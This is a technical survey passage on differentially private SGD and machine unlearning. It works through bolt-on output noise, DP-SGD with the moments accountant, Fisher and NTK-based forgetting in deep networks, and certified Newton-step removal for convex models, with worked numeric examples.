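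In *Bolt-on Differential Privacy for Scalable Stochastic Gradient Descent-based Analytics*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2017) run ordinary SGD and add noise once, to the final weights. Developers at several database companies had told them that none of the major tools for training models inside a database offered private SGD. The existing private methods made models less accurate and required changes deep in the training code. Adding the bolt-on method to one of these database tools took about ten lines of Python.

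The proof begins with the seed. Let R stand for all of SGD's random choices, r for one possible outcome of them, A(r; D) for the resulting weights and κ for the noise. The probability that the published weights fall in a set S is

$$P[A(R; D) + \kappa \in S] = \sum_r P[R = r]\; P[A(r; D) + \kappa \in S].$$

If SGD makes its random choices without looking at the data, P[R = r] is the same for D and D′. Suppose the noise is large enough that, for each r separately, the outputs A(r; D) + κ and A(r; D′) + κ are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable. Multiplying each of these inequalities by P[R = r] and adding them up proves the same inequality for the whole algorithm. The sensitivity therefore only has to cover pairs of runs that share a seed:

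$$\Delta = \max_{D, D'}\,\max_r\,\|A(r; D) - A(r; D')\|.$$

Two runs with different seeds may end far apart without harming the guarantee, because D and D′ make each seed equally likely.

This is the coupling of Hardt and colleagues, but the bound has to hold for every seed instead of on average. The argument fails if the random choices depend on the data, for instance if SGD draws records with a high loss more often. The argument also requires a fixed number of steps. Wu, Li and colleagues suggest that for strongly convex losses one could train until the training loss stops improving, but their proof does not cover this, because the runs on D and D′ might stop after different numbers of passes.

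If SGD drew each record independently, the worst seed would draw the differing record at every step. The convex bound would then be 2ηGT, which is 10,000 in the running example. Shuffling removes this problem, because every seed then uses the differing record exactly once per pass. For k passes on a smooth convex loss with η ≤ 2/β, this gives

$$\Delta \le 2k\eta G.$$

In the running example, this is the limit of 0.2 found earlier. The bound stays the same if SGD reshuffles the records before each pass.

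For a strongly convex loss, constant steps leave the sensitivity at about 0.02 in the example, since the differing record may come last. Wu, Li and colleagues instead use steps of η_t = 1/(μt), capped at 1/β. Each shared step then multiplies the distance by at most 1 − 1/t. If SGD uses the differing record at step t, its contribution to the distance after all T = kn steps is at most

$$\frac{2G}{\mu t}\prod_{i=t+1}^{T}\Big(1 - \frac{1}{i}\Big) = \frac{2G}{\mu t}\cdot\frac{t}{T} = \frac{2G}{\mu k n}.$$

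An early use moves the weights further but has more steps left to shrink it, and the two effects cancel exactly. The cap on the first few steps does not raise the bound. Adding up the k uses gives

$$\Delta \le \frac{2G}{\mu n},$$

or 0.004 in the example. This equals the average-case bound of Hardt and colleagues, but it holds for every seed and any number of passes.

The table shows how much noise the standard formula for the Gaussian mechanism requires in the running example at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, where σ is 4.85 times the sensitivity.

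| Training | Sensitivity Δ | σ per weight | Noise length, 50 weights | Noise length, 1 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex, ten passes, one record per step | 0.2 | 0.97 | 6.9 | 970 |
| Convex, ten passes, batches of 100 | 0.002 | 0.0097 | 0.069 | 9.7 |
| Strongly convex, constant steps | 0.02 | 0.098 | 0.69 | 98 |
| Strongly convex, decreasing steps | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.14 | 19 |

Since the loss changes by at most G per unit of distance, a noise vector of length 0.14 raises it by at most 0.14. A vector of length 970 gives no useful limit on the loss. For a linear model, though, the noise does less damage than its length suggests. If the input x has length at most 1, the noise shifts the model's score by a single normal draw with standard deviation at most σ, however many weights the model has. A shift of about 0.97 would outweigh many scores, but one of 0.019 would rarely change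 a decision. This limit on the standard deviation does not carry over to deep networks, because the noise in each layer distorts the input to the next.

The method can also achieve δ = 0 by using noise with density proportional to exp(−ε‖κ‖/Δ). The average length of this noise is dΔ/ε, which grows with d instead of √d. With a million weights and the settings in the first row of the table, the average length would be 200,000. This is why Wu, Li and colleagues compressed the images in MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, from 784 numbers each to 50.

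### What the bolt-on tests support

On MNIST and two other datasets, Wu, Li and colleagues reported up to four times the accuracy of two earlier methods that add noise at every step. In one convex test on MNIST, with ε = 4 and one record per step, accuracy fell from 71% after one pass to 45% after 20 passes because the sensitivity had grown twentyfold. Using batches of ten records brought the accuracy after 20 passes back to 71%.

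In the convex case, batches of size b lower the sensitivity to 2kηG/b because the differing record has only 1/b of the weight in its batch. Wu, Li and colleagues claim the same factor-of-b improvement for all their bounds, but this is wrong for decreasing step sizes. Batching also reduces each pass to n/b steps, so the number of steps T falls by the same factor as the record's weight. The two reductions cancel, and the bound remains 2G/(μn).

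A one-weight example confirms that batching does not reduce the sensitivity. With the loss μ(θ − z)²/2 and steps of 1/(μt), SGD returns exactly the average of the n records, whatever the batch size, so replacing a record moves the result by 1/n times the difference between the old and new values. Wu, Li and colleagues used batches of 50 in their main tests and divided the sensitivity by 50. Their proof therefore does not support the values of ε they state for the strongly convex tests, although the method remains valid with the larger noise.

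### DP-SGD: noise at every step

The bolt-on bounds require a convex loss. *An Empirical Study on the Intrinsic Privacy of SGD* (2019) used the convex bound to study how much privacy SGD's own randomness might provide, but for nonconvex models it could only measure sensitivity experimentally. Such measurements cannot support a privacy guarantee, because an untested record might have a larger effect.

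In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) avoided the problem by controlling each record's influence during training. They argued that adding enough noise to the finished weights to cover the worst case "would destroy the utility of the learned model". Their algorithm, DP-SGD, changes three parts of an SGD step.

It first draws a batch B_t by including each record independently with probability q, so the expected batch size is b = qn. It then computes each record's gradient g_i separately and *clips* it, which means shortening it to length G if it is longer:

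$$\bar g_i = \frac{g_i}{\max(1, \|g_i\|/G)}.$$

Finally, it adds Gaussian noise to the sum of the clipped gradients before taking the step:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \frac{\eta}{b}\Big(\sum_{i \in B_t} \bar g_i + \nu G\,\xi_t\Big).$$

Here ξ_t is a vector of independent standard normal draws, and the *noise multiplier* ν sets the size of the noise relative to the longest possible clipped gradient. Each record's gradient has to be clipped separately. Engineers often clip the average gradient to keep ordinary training from becoming erratic, but this does not limit the share that one record contributes.

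Abadi and colleagues call two datasets adjacent if one contains a record that the other lacks. This definition matches a deletion request more directly than one based on replacing a record. Removing a record changes the sum by at most G, so each step is a Gaussian mechanism with sensitivity G and standard deviation νG.

The theorems in the previous section bound the distance between two runs through all later steps, and without convexity each of those steps could enlarge it. The proof for DP-SGD instead assumes that an attacker sees the weights after every step. Given the weights θ_{t−1} that the attacker has seen, the two datasets produce gradient sums that differ by at most one clipped gradient, and the new noise masks that difference. Each comparison starts from a single set of weights, so the proof doesn't need a bound on how fast two runs would drift apart. It requires neither convexity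 nor smoothness, and clipping enforces the gradient bound that earlier proofs had to assume.

### Adding up the privacy loss

Each step reveals a little more about the records, and an *accountant* tracks the total. The simplest rule is that T steps, each with parameters ε₀ and δ₀, together satisfy differential privacy with parameters Tε₀ and Tδ₀, because the probability ratios of successive steps multiply. Abadi and colleagues give figures for q = 0.01, ν = 4 and 100 passes, or 10,000 steps. If every step used all the records, one step would have ε₀ ≈ 0.93 at δ₀ = 0.00001, and the simple rule would give a total ε above 9,000.

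Random sampling reduces this greatly. With probability 1 − q the batch omits the record, and the step is the same as it would be without the record in the dataset. If an event has probability p′ without the record, its probability with the record is at most

$$(1 - q)\,p' + q\,(e^{\varepsilon_0} p' + \delta_0) = \big(1 + q(e^{\varepsilon_0} - 1)\big)\,p' + q\delta_0.$$

For q = 0.01, this lowers the ε of one step from 0.93 to about 0.015, which still adds up to about 150 over 10,000 steps.

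The simple rule assumes that every step goes as badly as possible. For weights o that an attacker observes, the *privacy loss* is

$$c(o) = \ln\frac{P[A(D) = o]}{P[A(D') = o]},$$

with densities in place of probabilities for continuous weights. It measures how strongly o points to D instead of D′. In some steps the noise happens to make c positive and in others negative, so much of it cancels, and the total grows roughly with √T. A general result called the strong composition theorem uses this cancellation and gives ε = 9.34 for the 10,000 steps, at a total δ of 0.00001.

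The *moments accountant* of Abadi and colleagues also uses the fact that the noise is Gaussian. For a range of positive numbers λ, it computes a bound α(λ) on the logarithm of the average of e^{λc} in one step. These bounds add up over the steps, and Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can greatly exceed its average, turns the total into

$$\delta = \min_{\lambda}\,\exp\big(T\alpha(\lambda) - \lambda\varepsilon\big).$$

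When q is small, α(λ) is about q²λ(λ + 1)/(2ν²), so in the example Tα(λ) ≈ 0.031λ(λ + 1). Solving for ε at δ = 0.00001 gives

$$\varepsilon \approx 0.031(\lambda + 1) + \frac{11.5}{\lambda},$$

which is lowest near λ = 19, at about 1.23. Abadi and colleagues computed the moments numerically and got 1.26. After 400 passes, their accountant gives 2.55 and the strong composition theorem 24.22. These figures concern the same algorithm with the same noise, so the improvement from 9.34 to 1.26 comes entirely from better accounting.

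The accountant's figure of 1.26 is proved for DP-SGD that draws each batch independently. Abadi and colleagues note that, for efficiency, software shuffles the records and splits them into batches, a procedure the proof does not cover.

In other respects, the accountant's estimate is conservative. It assumes that every record's gradient has the full length G and points in a direction the rest of the batch does not share. *Gradients Look Alike* (2023) analyzed records individually and found that many have much better privacy than the standard figure, because other records in the batch produce similar updates, though an unusual record may not benefit. The accountant also counts the privacy loss from every intermediate set of weights, even if a company publishes only the last one, and later work tries to reduce this overestimate.

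Clipping and noise both reduce accuracy. On MNIST, Abadi and colleagues reached 90%, 95% and 97% accuracy at ε = 0.5, 2 and 8, compared with 98.3% without privacy. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of 50,000 small color photographs, they reached 67%, 70% and 73% at ε = 2, 4 and 8, compared with about 86% for the same kind of network without privacy. A low clipping threshold G can turn the average gradient in the wrong direction, but raising G increases the noise proportionally.

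### The two methods compared

On a smooth convex loss, the two methods need similar amounts of noise. The running example here uses batches of 500 (so q = 0.01), 100 passes, η = 0.01 and a noise multiplier of 4. Each DP-SGD step adds noise with a standard deviation of ηνG/b = 0.00008 to every weight, and over 10,000 steps the independent draws accumulate to a standard deviation of 0.00008 × √10,000 = 0.008. Removing a record moves the final weights by at most kηG/b = 0.002, so by the exact formula for Gaussian noise, the bolt-on method needs a σ of about 0.006 for the same ε of 1.26.

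Without convexity, and with β = 1, the expansion factor (1 + ηβ)^T alone is about 10⁴³, which makes the sensitivity bound and the bolt-on noise enormous. DP-SGD needs the same noise as before. *Gradient Perturbation is Underrated for Differentially Private Convex Optimization* (2019) compares the constants used in each proof. Output perturbation depends on the gradient bound, smoothness and strong convexity of the loss over the whole run, while gradient perturbation depends only on the gradient bound, which clipping provides. Later steps can also correct some of the noise that DP-SGD adds early on, but no step follows to correct noise added to the finished weights.

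The bolt-on method has practical advantages where its assumptions hold. It leaves the gradients undistorted and adds almost nothing to the training time. In tests by Wu, Li and colleagues, the methods that add noise at every step ran two to three times slower with batches of ten. The engineer can also add the bolt-on noise after training ends, provided the training followed the rules on shuffling and step sizes. DP-SGD must be used from the first step, because noise in later steps does not make up for unclipped gradients in earlier ones.

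## 2019 to 2020: selective forgetting in deep networks

Bolt-on noise needs a convex loss, and DP-SGD has to run from the first training step, so neither helps a company that receives a deletion request after training a deep network with ordinary SGD. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) proposed changing the weights of such a network after training. They based the approach on the connection between differential privacy and the stability of SGD. They had to assume stability for deep networks because no theorem gave them a useful number. They then derived a bound on how much information about the forgotten records remains if two training runs end close together.

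### Scrubbing functions and readout functions

Golatkar and colleagues call their unlearning algorithm U a *scrubbing function*. It takes the trained weights and the forget set F and returns new, usually noisy, weights. A *readout function* f is anything an attacker might compute from the weights, such as the network's error or confidence on the forgotten images.

They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability densities p and q it is

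$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \int p(\theta)\,\ln\frac{p(\theta)}{q(\theta)}\,d\theta,$$

which is the average of the privacy loss that an accountant tracks for DP-SGD. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Scrubbing is perfect for a readout f if

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(f(U(A(D), F))\,\big\|\,f(U_0(A(D \setminus F)))\big) = 0$$

for some function U₀ that does not depend on F. Without that restriction, an engineer could leave the trained model untouched and let U₀ ignore its input and train a new model on all of D. The two sides would then match although U had removed nothing.

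Applying the same function to two random outputs never increases the KL divergence between them. A bound on the KL divergence between the weights therefore holds for every possible readout. If the forget set is drawn at random, the average KL divergence also limits the information, in nats, that an attacker can extract about it.

This condition is weaker than differential privacy. Like certified unlearning, it protects only the chosen forget set, and only after scrubbing, so the engineer can train with ordinary SGD. The KL divergence is also an average, so it can be small even when a rare outcome has a large privacy loss. An outcome with a probability of 0.001 and a privacy loss of 100 adds only 0.1 nats, but an attacker who sees it can be almost certain that the model trained on F. Conversely, (ε, 0)-indistinguishability implies a KL divergence of at most ε, because no outcome then has a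 privacy loss above ε.

A useless U, such as the all-zero one discussed earlier, satisfies this condition too. Golatkar and colleagues therefore minimize a sum they call the *Forgetting Lagrangian*:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{D \setminus F}(U(\theta))\big] + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(U(A(D), F)\,\big\|\,U_0(A(D \setminus F))\big).$$

The first term is the loss on the retain set, and the second is the remaining information. A larger λ increases forgetting but reduces accuracy.

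### The Local Forgetting Bound

The KL term compares two distributions over all possible seeds, which nobody can compute for a deep network. The *Local Forgetting Bound* replaces it with comparisons between runs that share a seed. Let p_r be the density of the scrubbed weights after training on D with seed r, and q_r the density of U₀'s output after training on D∖F with the same seed. Each seed is equally likely for both datasets, so the overall densities are the mixtures p = Σ P[r] p_r and q = Σ P[r] q_r. The bound is

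$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) \le \sum_r P[r]\,\mathrm{KL}(p_r\,\|\,q_r).$$

The proof uses the log-sum inequality. For positive numbers a_r and b_r with totals a and b,

$$a \ln\frac{a}{b} \le \sum_r a_r \ln\frac{a_r}{b_r}.$$

This holds because x ln x is convex. If each ratio a_r/b_r has weight b_r/b, the average ratio is a/b, and the average of a convex function is at least its value at the average. For a fixed weight vector θ, let a_r = P[r] p_r(θ) and b_r = P[r] q_r(θ). The factor P[r] cancels inside the logarithm on the right, and integrating both sides over θ gives the bound.

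Hardt and colleagues had also coupled runs by seed, and Wu, Li and colleagues had used the same argument for (ε, δ)-indistinguishability.

The bound becomes concrete with Gaussian noise. Suppose U moves the weights to h(θ) and adds noise with covariance matrix Σ, while U₀ only adds noise of the same kind. For a fixed seed, the two outputs are then normal distributions with the same covariance and different centers. If the centers are u and v, the logarithm of the density ratio at a point x is

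$$\tfrac{1}{2}(x - v)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x - v) - \tfrac{1}{2}(x - u)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x - u).$$

Averaging over draws x from the distribution centered at u leaves ½(u − v)ᵀΣ⁻¹(u − v). With θ = A(r; D) and θ′ = A(r; D∖F), the bound is therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[(h(\theta) - \theta')^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(\theta) - \theta')\big].$$

If U only adds noise with standard deviation σ to each weight, the right-hand side is E‖θ − θ′‖²/(2σ²). Stability keeps the numerator small, since it is the mean squared distance between the weights from two runs with the same seed. In the running example with a convex loss and shuffled records, the unsquared distance is at most 0.2 for every seed, so with the bolt-on noise of σ = 0.97 the right-hand side is at most 0.021 nats.

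The formula also suggests that when the distance is larger, an engineer can scrub by choosing h to bring the weights closer to θ′, adding more noise in the directions where the two models differ, or both.

### Quadratic losses and the Newton step

On a quadratic loss, a suitable h removes the difference completely. Golatkar and colleagues consider gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Let H be the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the loss on D and θ* its minimum, and let H̃ and θ̃* be the same for D∖F. Under gradient flow, the displacement from the minimum after time t is e^(−Ht) times what it was at the start. One can therefore run training on D backwards to its starting weights θ₀, and then run it forwards on the retain set:

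$$\theta_0 = \theta^* + e^{Ht}(\theta - \theta^*), \qquad h(\theta) = \tilde\theta^* + e^{-\tilde H t}(\theta_0 - \tilde\theta^*).$$

The result is exactly what retraining from the same start would have given, and no noise is necessary. But running training backwards with e^(Ht) magnifies any error in the steep directions, so Golatkar and colleagues had to cap the exponents to keep the expression from diverging.

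After long training the starting point no longer matters, and h becomes the Newton step

$$h(\theta) = \theta - \tilde H^{-1}\nabla L_{D \setminus F}(\theta).$$

A quadratic loss has gradient H̃v at a displacement v from its minimum, so multiplying the gradient by H̃⁻¹ recovers v. For a model that is the average of n numbers, this Newton step gives exactly the average of the numbers that remain. If θ minimizes the loss on all of D, the summed gradient of the retained records cancels that of the forgotten records. The engineer can then compute the step from the forget set and a stored Hessian, without the rest of the data. Work on convex models that began in the same year turned the Newton step into a method with certificates.

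Golatkar and colleagues tested the time-dependent formula on logistic regression, whose loss is not quadratic, by forgetting one of the two clusters in a class. They trained 100 models with different seeds on each dataset to estimate both distributions. After scrubbing, the distributions overlapped almost perfectly and differed by less than 1 nat.

### Fisher forgetting

For deep networks, h(θ) will miss θ′, and noise has to cover the error. Suppose the error has variance σ_h² in every direction. In a direction where the retain-set loss has curvature c, noise of variance s raises the loss by cs/2 on average and leaves σ_h²/(2s) nats. The Forgetting Lagrangian for that direction is

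$$\frac{c s}{2} + \frac{\lambda\sigma_h^2}{2s}, \qquad \text{with its minimum at } s = \sqrt{\lambda\sigma_h^2 / c}.$$

The standard deviation of the best noise is thus proportional to c^(−1/4), so a direction that is 10,000 times flatter gets ten times as much noise. The retain-set loss is flat along weights that matter for the forgotten images but hardly matter for the others, so those weights get the most noise.

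A full Hessian has d² entries, far too many to store. Golatkar and colleagues replaced it with the Fisher information matrix J, which averages the products of pairs of entries in the gradient of the log-probability, with the labels drawn from the model's own predictions. For logistic regression the two matrices coincide, as *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) also points out. They kept only the diagonal of J, one number per weight. This was too crude for a Newton step, so they dropped the step and only added noise:

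$$U(\theta) = \theta + (\lambda\sigma_h^2)^{1/4}\,J^{-1/4}\,\xi,$$

where ξ is a vector of independent standard normal draws. This is *Fisher forgetting*. In their experiments J^(−1/2) worked better than J^(−1/4), so the noise they actually used was not the derived optimum. An alternative, *variational forgetting*, searches for the covariance directly by minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{D \setminus F}(\theta + \Sigma^{1/2}\xi)\big] - \lambda \ln\det\Sigma,$$

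which adds as much noise in every direction as the retain-set loss will tolerate.

When h(θ) = θ, h does not move the two models closer together, so they must already be close. *Evaluating Machine Unlearning via Epistemic Uncertainty* (2022) describes Fisher forgetting as assuming this closeness and providing no guarantee.

To make the assumption plausible, Golatkar and colleagues pretrained each network on a different image collection and then fine-tuned it on D, with and without F. Both fine-tuning runs are short and start from the same weights, so they have less opportunity to diverge. Golatkar and colleagues already knew about the sensitivity early in training that Kwok and colleagues later measured. Because it relies on pretraining, the method cannot forget anything in the pretraining data.

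As evidence that the original and retrained models are close, Golatkar and colleagues plotted the retain-set loss along the straight line between them and found it convex and almost flat. Adding noise along that line would hide the difference between the models while barely raising the loss. However, Fisher forgetting cannot use that line, because finding it requires the retrained model.

### Tests on small image classifiers

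The experiments used a small All-CNN and a ResNet-18 with half the usual number of filters, on CIFAR-10 and Lacuna-10, a collection of photographs of ten celebrities. The task was to make each network forget either a whole class or 100 images from one class. The table gives the results for forgetting 100 images, averaged over three seeds, with the figures for the retrained network in parentheses. The last column is the Local Forgetting Bound.

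| Data and network | Error on forgotten images | Error on retained images | Test error | Bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, All-CNN | 23.3% (19.3%) | 8.0% (0.0%) | 19.8% (14.6%) | 33,400 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 16.0% (25.2%) | 7.6% (0.0%) | 21.9% (17.5%) | 46,000 |
| Lacuna-10, All-CNN | 8.0% (15.3%) | 4.8% (0.0%) | 14.5% (10.3%) | 3,300 |
| Lacuna-10, ResNet | 17.7% (29.0%) | 10.4% (0.0%) | 24.5% (18.2%) | 2,600 |

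In the first row, Fisher forgetting brings the error on the forgotten images to within seed variation of the target. In the other three rows, it leaves that error well below a retrained network's. Part of the rise in error is general damage, since the noise also made the networks fail on images they were supposed to keep. The definition permits this damage because U₀ adds noise to the retrained network too.

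Simpler methods were less effective at forgetting. After further training on the retain set alone, the All-CNN still correctly classified all 100 CIFAR-10 images it was meant to forget. The same happened when Golatkar and colleagues reversed the gradient for those images, or gave them random labels and continued training.

Some of the simpler methods reached the right error rates when applied to a whole class, so the authors also measured relearning time. They trained each scrubbed network on the full dataset again and counted the passes until the loss on the forgotten images fell to a fixed threshold. Networks scrubbed with the simpler methods relearned the images very quickly, which suggests that most of the information was still in the weights. Networks scrubbed with Fisher or variational noise took longer, closer to the time a retrained network needed.

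Random labels could even make the forgotten images easier to identify. The network's predictions for them were mostly about as uncertain as random guesses, whereas a retrained network often makes fairly confident predictions for images it has never seen. Golatkar and colleagues call this the "Streisand effect", after the singer whose attempt to suppress a photograph of her house made the photograph famous.

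### What a bound of thousands of nats means

Pinsker's inequality turns a KL divergence into a limit on an attacker. The share of scrubbed models that any test catches, minus its false-positive rate, is at most

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}.$$

For the convex example, at 0.021 nats, the limit is 0.10. At 2 nats the limit reaches 1, which every test satisfies anyway. The bounds for deep networks range from 2,600 nats to 458,000 nats, the latter for forgetting a whole CIFAR-10 class with the All-CNN. The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, also standard, gives a nontrivial bound for any KL divergence, but at 2,600 nats it guarantees only that the attacker's two error rates add up to at least 3 × 10⁻¹¹³⁰.

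For an attacker who knows the seed, the figure of 2,600 nats is the exact KL divergence between two normal distributions. If it comes mainly from the distance between their centers, they are √5,200, or about 72, standard deviations of the noise apart, so the noise would hide almost nothing. If the seed is secret, the figure is only an upper bound and doesn't prove that an attack would succeed, because the unknown seed may make the difference harder to detect.

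The bound is more informative as a limit on reconstruction. For 100 CIFAR-10 images, 33,400 nats is about 60 bytes per image, compared with 3,072 bytes for the raw pixels. If the figure held on average over seeds and forget sets, the weights could not contain verbatim copies of all the forgotten images, though they could easily hold the one bit per image that reveals membership. Golatkar and colleagues computed each bound from one seed per trained pair, although the theorem requires an average over seeds.

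The calculation also requires θ′, the weights of the retrained network. The calculation is useful for research, but a company that has computed θ′ can simply deploy that network.

### Linearized networks

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2020), in *Forgetting Outside the Box*, traced the damage from Fisher forgetting to the distance between the original and retrained weights, which was large enough to require too much noise. Their new method first moves the weights toward the retrained model. It assumes that fine-tuning changes the pretrained weights θ₀ so little that the network's output φ is nearly linear in the change:

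$$\varphi(x; \theta) \approx \varphi(x; \theta_0) + \nabla\varphi(x; \theta_0)\,(\theta - \theta_0).$$

With a squared-error loss, fine-tuning is then ordinary linear regression. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the gradients ∇φ for every training image and class, and Y the vector of labels. If the network has more weights than X has rows, gradient flow ends at the exact fit closest to θ₀:

$$\theta_{\text{lin}}(D) = \theta_0 + X^{\top}(XX^{\top})^{-1}\,(Y - \varphi(\theta_0)).$$

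The matrix XXᵀ is called the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Scrubbing adds the shift θ_lin(D∖F) − θ_lin(D), then a smaller amount of Fisher noise to cover the approximation error. Both linear solutions fit the retained images exactly, so the shift leaves the linearized network's outputs on them unchanged. A Newton step cannot supply this shift, because a network with more weights than data has many directions in which the loss is flat, and its Hessian therefore has no inverse. The NTK solution also determines where training ends along those directions.

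To improve the approximation, Golatkar and colleagues added a penalty during fine-tuning that pulled the weights toward their pretrained values. They also rescaled the shift with a geometric correction, because the linear solution underestimated how far SGD moves the weights. With these changes, the scrubbed networks' error rates and vulnerability to a simple membership inference attack fell within the range of retrained networks.

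*Forgetting Outside the Box* also bounds what an attacker can learn from the outputs alone. This bound compares outputs on the queried images rather than weights, so it depends on the number of queries and not on d. For one query, it was far smaller than the bound for the weights at the same test error. Queries with the forgotten images revealed more than queries with other images, and specially constructed queries might reveal even more. Golatkar and colleagues left open whether an attacker with unlimited queries could recover everything the weights contain.

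These tests used only 500 training images from five classes, 25 of which were to be forgotten. The kernel matrix has a row and a column for each pair of image and class, so it has about 5.6 million entries for the 475 retained images. For all 50,000 training images and ten classes of CIFAR-10, it would have 250 billion entries and take up a terabyte at four bytes per entry.

### Weights that never need to forget

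Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks*, avoided both the approximation error and the giant matrix by training a linearized network in the first place. They divide the data into *core* data, which nobody will ask to have removed, and *user* data. Ordinary deep learning on the core data produces core weights θ_c, which then stay fixed. The user data train a separate vector u, and the model's output is

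$$\varphi(x; \theta_c) + \nabla\varphi(x; \theta_c)\,u.$$

The training loss for u is squared error plus a penalty (μ/2)‖u‖², so it is quadratic and strongly convex. This makes the exact minimizer provably stable: removing m of the n user records moves it by at most 2mG/(μn), where G bounds the gradients in a ball that contains all the possible minimizers. The engineer can forget all the user data at once by setting u to zero.

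To forget some of it, the engineer takes a Newton step. The Hessian is too large to invert, but the step is the vector v that minimizes ½vᵀH̃v − gᵀv, where g is the retain-set gradient at u, and SGD can find v approximately. Noise of size σ then hides the remaining error. After K steps of SGD with batches of b records, the information left in the weights over a series of requests of m records each is at most

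$$\frac{\gamma^K c_0\big(c_1 (m/n)^2/\sigma^2 + d\big) + c_2/(b\sigma^2)}{1 - (1 + \alpha)\gamma^K}, \qquad \gamma = 1 - \frac{\mu^2}{\beta^2},$$

where c₀, c₁ and c₂ are positive constants and α is a positive number small enough to keep the denominator positive. More steps shrink the γ^K terms, but the term c₂/(bσ²), which comes from the randomness of mini-batches, remains.

Golatkar and colleagues tested the method on a ResNet-50 with several image datasets, removing 10% of the user data in ten requests. Each request needed only two or three passes over the data, compared with 50 for retraining, and the scrubbed models matched retrained ones on every readout. Accuracy was comparable to fine-tuning the whole network. For the aircraft and bird datasets, the researchers placed 30% of the task's own images in the core data, which was exempt from removal requests.

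The theorem gives little support for such short runs. It assumes constant steps of size μ/β². With μ = 0.0005, one of the values in the experiments, and β = 1 for illustration, γ^K falls by only 0.025% in 1,000 steps. The experiments used larger steps and momentum, which the theorem does not cover. Raising the penalty μ also makes forgetting easier but the model less accurate. Golatkar and colleagues concluded that removing information efficiently and directly from a nonconvex deep network was still an unsolved problem.

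### Independent comparisons

Fisher forgetting remains a common baseline, for instance in *SMI* (2026), a paper on auditing unlearned models. Other researchers have found that it is slow and reduces accuracy. *MUBox* (2025) compared 23 unlearning methods on forgetting one class. Test accuracy was 57.0% after Fisher forgetting and 80.8% after the NTK method, compared with 93.0% after retraining.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, tested four approximate methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. They averaged each method's gap to retraining over four measures: accuracy on the forgotten, retained and test images, and the result of a membership inference attack. When forgetting a class, Fisher forgetting had the smallest average gap, 5.3 percentage points, but its code deletes the class's output from the network, which the other methods do not do.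 When forgetting a random 10% of the images, Fisher forgetting had the largest gap, 5.1 points. It also took 38 minutes, compared with 42 for retraining, because the Fisher matrix is hard to compute in parallel. Continuing to train on the retain set took about two minutes and left a gap of 2.7 points.

In *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023) found that Fisher forgetting was even slower than retraining. In one test, they swapped the labels of 100 training images between two classes and then tried to make a ResNet forget those images. The original network confused the two classes on 92 of 200 test images. Retraining reduced this to 18, the NTK method to 52 and Fisher forgetting only to 79. After Fisher forgetting, the network also misclassified 26% of the retained images from the two classes. Kurmanji and colleagues suspect that the retrained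 weights are farther from the original ones than both methods assume. But the mislabeled images made up a fifth of the training set, and the stability argument is meant for small forget sets, so the assumption is much less likely to hold in this test than for a single person's deletion request.

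## 2019 to 2021: forgetting with proof for convex models

Golatkar and colleagues had to assume that a deep network trained with the forget set ends up close to one trained without it. For strongly convex losses, this can be proved. In the running example, with n = 50,000 records, G = 1 and μ = 0.01, removing or replacing one record moves the minimum by at most 0.004. From 2019 on, researchers used this stability to build unlearning algorithms with proofs.

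Cao and Yang had required the updated model to equal the retrained one, but Ginart and colleagues needed a definition that made sense for randomized training. They counted a deletion as successful if the updated model had the same distribution as a retrained model, or nearly the same by a measure borrowed from differential privacy. They applied the exact version to k-means, which sorts records into k clusters around k centers. One of their two algorithms rounds the centers to a random grid, so removing a record usually leaves the rounded centers unchanged and only occasionally requires a new run. On six datasets, their algorithms made deletion over 100 times more efficient on average, with clusters about as good as those of the standard method.

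K-means has a structure that most models lack. For models trained by minimizing a loss, the engineer needs another way to remove or hide the difference from the retrained model.

### One Newton step and a random tilt

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, close most of the gap with a single Newton step. Their models are linear, such as logistic regression, and training minimizes

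$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; z_i) + \frac{\mu n}{2}\|\theta\|^2.$$

At the minimum θ* all the gradients cancel. Taking out the record z, with its share of the penalty, leaves the others out of balance by g = ∇ℓ(θ*; z) + μθ*. Let H be the Hessian of the loss on the retained records. The Newton step

$$\theta^- = \theta^* + H^{-1}g$$

gives exactly the retrained model when the loss is quadratic, as in least-squares regression, and then needs no noise.

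For logistic regression the curvature changes along the way, and a small summed gradient u remains at θ⁻. Suppose every record has length at most 1, and let τ bound how fast the second derivative of the loss changes. The Hessian then changes by at most τ(n − 1) per unit of distance. The step has length ‖H⁻¹g‖, so the error in the gradient is at most τ(n − 1) times the square of that length. Since g is no longer than 2G and H curves by at least μ(n − 1) in every direction,

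$$\|u\| \le \tau(n-1)\,\|H^{-1}g\|^2 \le \frac{4\tau G^2}{\mu^2(n-1)}.$$

Logistic regression has τ = 1/4 and G = 1, so in the running example ‖u‖ is at most 0.2. Dividing this by the curvature of 500 shows that the new weights are within 0.0004 of the retrained ones. The same bounds allow a gap of up to 0.004 before the step, so the step reduces the maximum gap by nine tenths. Doubling the number of records cuts the maximum remaining gap to a quarter of its size.

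A small residual can still reveal the removed record, because the residual's direction may identify it. Guo and colleagues give the example of a linear regression in which the i-th record involves only the i-th weight. Training makes that weight nonzero if the data include the record and leaves it at exactly zero otherwise, so even a weight of 0.0001 after unlearning shows that the model was trained on the record.

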